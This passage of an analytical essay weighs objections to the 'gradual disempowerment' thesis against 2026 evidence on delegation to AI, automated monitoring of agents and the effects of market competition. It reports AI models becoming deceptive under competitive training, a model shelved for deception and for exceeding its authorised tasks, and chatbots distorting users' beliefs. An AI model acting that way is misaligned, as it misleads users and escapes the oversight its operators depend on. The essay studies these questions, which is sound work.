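Greenblatt is not worried about owners letting AI make their decisions, because he cares about who ultimately gets to spend the profits. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, develops this into the most direct objection to the paper. He agrees that human wages will disappear, but argues that people who own capital will keep earning from it and can have their AIs invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages of their own, all income goes to people. Competition gives owners no reason to change this, because an owner can let her AIs make money without any oversight and still keep all of it.

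Tyler Cowen was more hopeful in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). People were already copying the Chinese company DeepSeek's models for very little money, so he saw no reason why the future shouldn't be fairly decentralised, with checks and balances and "plenty of human ownership". He also asked when humans had ever been in control. Mowshowitz replied that Cowen was assuming people would control the AI they owned. Even if everyone had a powerful and obedient AI, he argued, each person or company would have to put it in charge or lose to somebody who did. He also expects many owners to turn their AIs into fully independent agents. Competition would explain why owners stop supervising their AIs but not why they would give away the earnings, and on that point Davidson has the better argument.

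An owner who collects all the income without supervising anything still has legal ownership and can decide how to spend the money, but it is less certain that this will last. Kulveit answered Davidson with the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The name still refers to him, but he no longer makes those decisions. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly: Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. The king's power also passed to other people, so the example is better evidence that a title can outlast control than that everyone could lose control at once.

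Property also depends on a state that enforces it. Duvenaud pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If wages disappear, most people will be in the pensioner's position, relying on a state that no longer needs their work. Many would have little property to begin with. Duvenaud noted that, at the time of the discussion, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so they could not earn returns that might have replaced their wages.

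These arguments make a concentration of power seem more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. Davidson doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves, when they would have truthful AI advisers and so few parties would need to agree. If alignment is solved, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit thinks Davidson misjudges who would be in charge. He expects a government's AIs to serve the state as an institution, while its leaders merely approve what the AIs decide. If the AIs served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which he expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight.

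A president with that power would certainly count as a person in control of AI, and so would the members of a small group of major shareholders. AI would then be "controlled by people", as Andreessen puts it, but only by a few of them. Andreessen fears such an outcome himself, but on Davidson's account it could come from ordinary competition, without anyone setting out to seize power, as owners replace workers and states stop needing taxpayers.

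## How much control has been handed over, and did competition cause it?

By December 2026 there were measurements of how much people delegate to AI, though most came from software work and many from one company, Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone has lost effective control. It is even harder to establish whether competition caused the delegation, because a count of delegated decisions doesn't include people's reasons for delegating them.

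### Inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the code added to the company's software, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

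A company can delegate coding and still make all the important decisions, so Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". AI leads when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The estimate rose from 1% in March to 26% in August (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). People supervise this work, and Anthropic says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of it. Anthropic's own models produce the ratings, so the estimate is rough, but such a large rise in five months is probably more than rating error.

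Anthropic is rapidly delegating work to AI. Whether it is losing effective control depends on how well it can still check that work and take it back.

Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. It screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it made more than a billion screening decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. At more than 370 decisions a second, software must do nearly all of the screening. People can design the screen and study the actions it blocks, but they have to trust its judgment on the actions it allows.

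People at Anthropic still review code, and The Decoder, a news site, reports that human review has become the new bottleneck there. The delay is good evidence that the checks are real, but it also means that a rival willing to review less could move faster.

How much Anthropic would lose by taking the work back is harder to judge. If its engineers went back to their 2024 pace tomorrow, they would each produce about 2% of the code they contribute now. The volume of code is a poor measure of its value, though, and the company might not need much of it. Anthropic is also better placed than the insurer with no claims staff, because its engineers can read and write code. It could run its business by hand, but probably too slowly to stay among the leading developers.

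OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

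These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check them only in part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Competition clearly did affect control here, though it reduced the public's ability to see what is going on and not the company's.

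### Outside the AI companies

Most firms are much further behind. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and use at work is rising gradually. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures overstate delegation, because a firm that uses AI to draft emails counts as a user even if it has handed over no decisions.

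Three quarters of firms still do business without AI, so most firms do not currently need it to survive. Competitive pressure may not have reached them yet. Change is faster in software, where agents are most useful. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. But a critic who expects competition to drive delegation everywhere has to explain why firms that hold back can still survive in so many markets.

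### Do people stop checking?

Hendrycks predicts that people will stop checking an AI's work after a long run without errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It covers Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs code for a user. By default, the tool asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

People with fewer than 50 sessions gave full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. This increase fits Hendrycks's story, but experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving every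 step. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same approach.

This reading is plausible, but interruptions are a weaker sign of oversight than they seem. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had what they needed. Users who have stopped reading each step can also interrupt only over the mistakes they notice. People who distrust the tool probably give it up early, so users who reach 750 sessions are not typical of those who begin. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from who stays rather than from anyone becoming less careful.

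Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions could mean that Claude had improved, that people were paying less attention, or both, and the count alone isn't enough to tell.

Anthropic also looked at how its customers' own software uses Claude, in a sample of nearly a million actions. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are least involved in the work that is hardest for them to follow. But only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic often can't see whether a customer reviews the results later.

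Data from Claude Code goes against the idea that competition is already pushing people to delegate as much as they can. Its longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, but they lengthened smoothly, without a jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them. Users gave up control only as they came to trust the models.

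Utah decided in advance how physician oversight of a prescribing AI would loosen. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), an AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions in October without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

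If the physician finds no serious errors in 100 independent cases, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, since at that rate a clean run of 100 would happen about one time in twenty. After 500 clean cases, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.6%. That rate seems acceptable for acne, especially since the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

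The pilot is a good example of delegation without loss of control. Doctors still know how to treat acne, so the state could end the pilot with little disruption. But such steps accumulate. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, and first prescriptions are a larger responsibility than renewals.

### What individual users hand over

People also delegate decisions in their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

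The study looks for signs that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A smaller model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from automated summaries instead of reading the conversations.

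Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort somebody's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million, and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret following advice don't tell the chatbot.

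In some cases, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, sent its words almost unchanged, and came back for the next message, continuing for 50 to 100 exchanges. Some users who sent such messages later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues connect this to gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with fully autonomous AI. These human-AI teams might produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, yet still beat people working alone because they are faster or more capable. Important economic and cultural work could then drift away from human values even though every team still formally included a person.

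The argument holds only if the distortion is common in work where teams compete, and the study suggests it isn't. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in software development. People seem to hand over personal decisions, such as what to write in a love message, because they are lonely, unsure or in distress, and competition between users has little to do with it.

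Competition between AI companies may matter more. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to the average conversation. A company that trains its models on such ratings, or that fears losing users to a more flattering chatbot, has a reason not to fix the problem. These potentially harmful conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

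### Does competition make AI behave worse?

Batu El and James Zou tested the effect of competition more directly in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience simulated by language models, then trained the writing models on what won the audience over. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful.

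The experiment supports Hendrycks's point that an AI willing to break rules may do better for its owner, since the seller makes sales while the model lies to buyers. But it tests how models behave under competition, and nobody in it chose whether to delegate a decision, so it doesn't show whether competition makes people delegate more. Training a model to please an audience might also make it less honest even when it has no rival.

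Experts take the pressure seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 of them to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, ranked among the five most severe. The experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at 16.6% if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations", their estimate fell to 10% or below, so they apparently thought the risk could be reduced. These are opinions about the future, though, and the experts could share a mistaken theory.

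### What companies do when caution is expensive

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written competitive pressure into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge this publicly and press the US government to regulate.

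That reasoning is sound for one company, but every company can use it. Once one developer has dropped a safeguard, each of the others can truthfully say that keeping it would do little good. The clauses allow developers to drop safeguards in this situation but don't require it, so they are evidence that developers expect competitive pressure, not that they have given in to it.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and that it won't slow down on its own beyond letting outside evaluators in. This is the closest an owner comes to saying that competition makes it delegate. Companies do have a legal incentive to list every danger to their business in such a filing, and Anthropic might well want AI that builds AI even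 without rivals. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests that competition plays a part, since it says the company would expect its figures, including the 26%, to shift if developers coordinated on their pace.

Two AI companies held back models in the autumn of 2026 despite competitive pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, with more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the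 delay.

OpenAI's decision fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that poorly controlled AI does badly in the market. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a company could shelve it out of self-interest. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, which suggests that OpenAI lost little time. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company can choose caution under pressure, because nothing had gone wrong and no customer was complaining.

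The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The estimate comes from a model, not observation, but a low figure makes sense because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay and the announcement doesn't bind anybody else. So a single company can slow down a little, but it can't do much about the race by itself.

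Both decisions were about when to train or release a model. A less conspicuous part of Amodei's announcement was about delegation. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, choosing not to delegate its most commercially valuable work to its best model during that time. If it keeps to this while rivals don't, that will be direct evidence against the claim that competitors can't hold back, though in early December it was too soon to tell.

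### Where is the resistance?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, says he thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh leave out the people who would resist. Both describe feedback that makes each loss of influence worse, but neither, he argues, allows for feedback in the other direction. In both, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which he finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies.

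Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The two-firm example partly answers this by showing how people can walk through even when all of them would prefer that nobody did. Jedlička's point about expectations is better. When customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, whatever the state of its accounts. Similarly, people may act on what they expect AI to do long before it does it. They may organise, vote or demand laws, and so change the course the scenario assumed.

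On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

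The votes are evidence for Jedlička and against any scenario in which nobody objects. Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution rather than the loss of human control, but this hardly matters to his argument, because people can slow a process down without sharing the critics' theory of it. However, a company that loses a vote in one town can look for another, much as firms in Critch's third story move to countries with looser rules. Forty towns acting separately may raise the price of computing power without changing how anyone uses it.

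National rules would be harder to avoid. In December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Critch's boards had no agreement of this kind, but these companies are acting together, so none of them loses ground to the others by hiring an auditor.

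The commitments are voluntary, though, and no Chinese developer has made them. They apply to companies that build AI or supply its chips, not to companies that use it, such as the insurer that lets its claims staff go. An auditor could find that every control at Anthropic works while thousands of Anthropic's customers have stopped checking what Claude does for them.

Kulveit and his co-authors could also accept everything that happened in November and keep their forecast, since economies and states still needed people in 2026. The voters who rejected data centers had jobs, paid taxes and could make trouble for politicians who ignored them. Jedlička's objection would face a harder test later, if people had to resist after losing much of that leverage.
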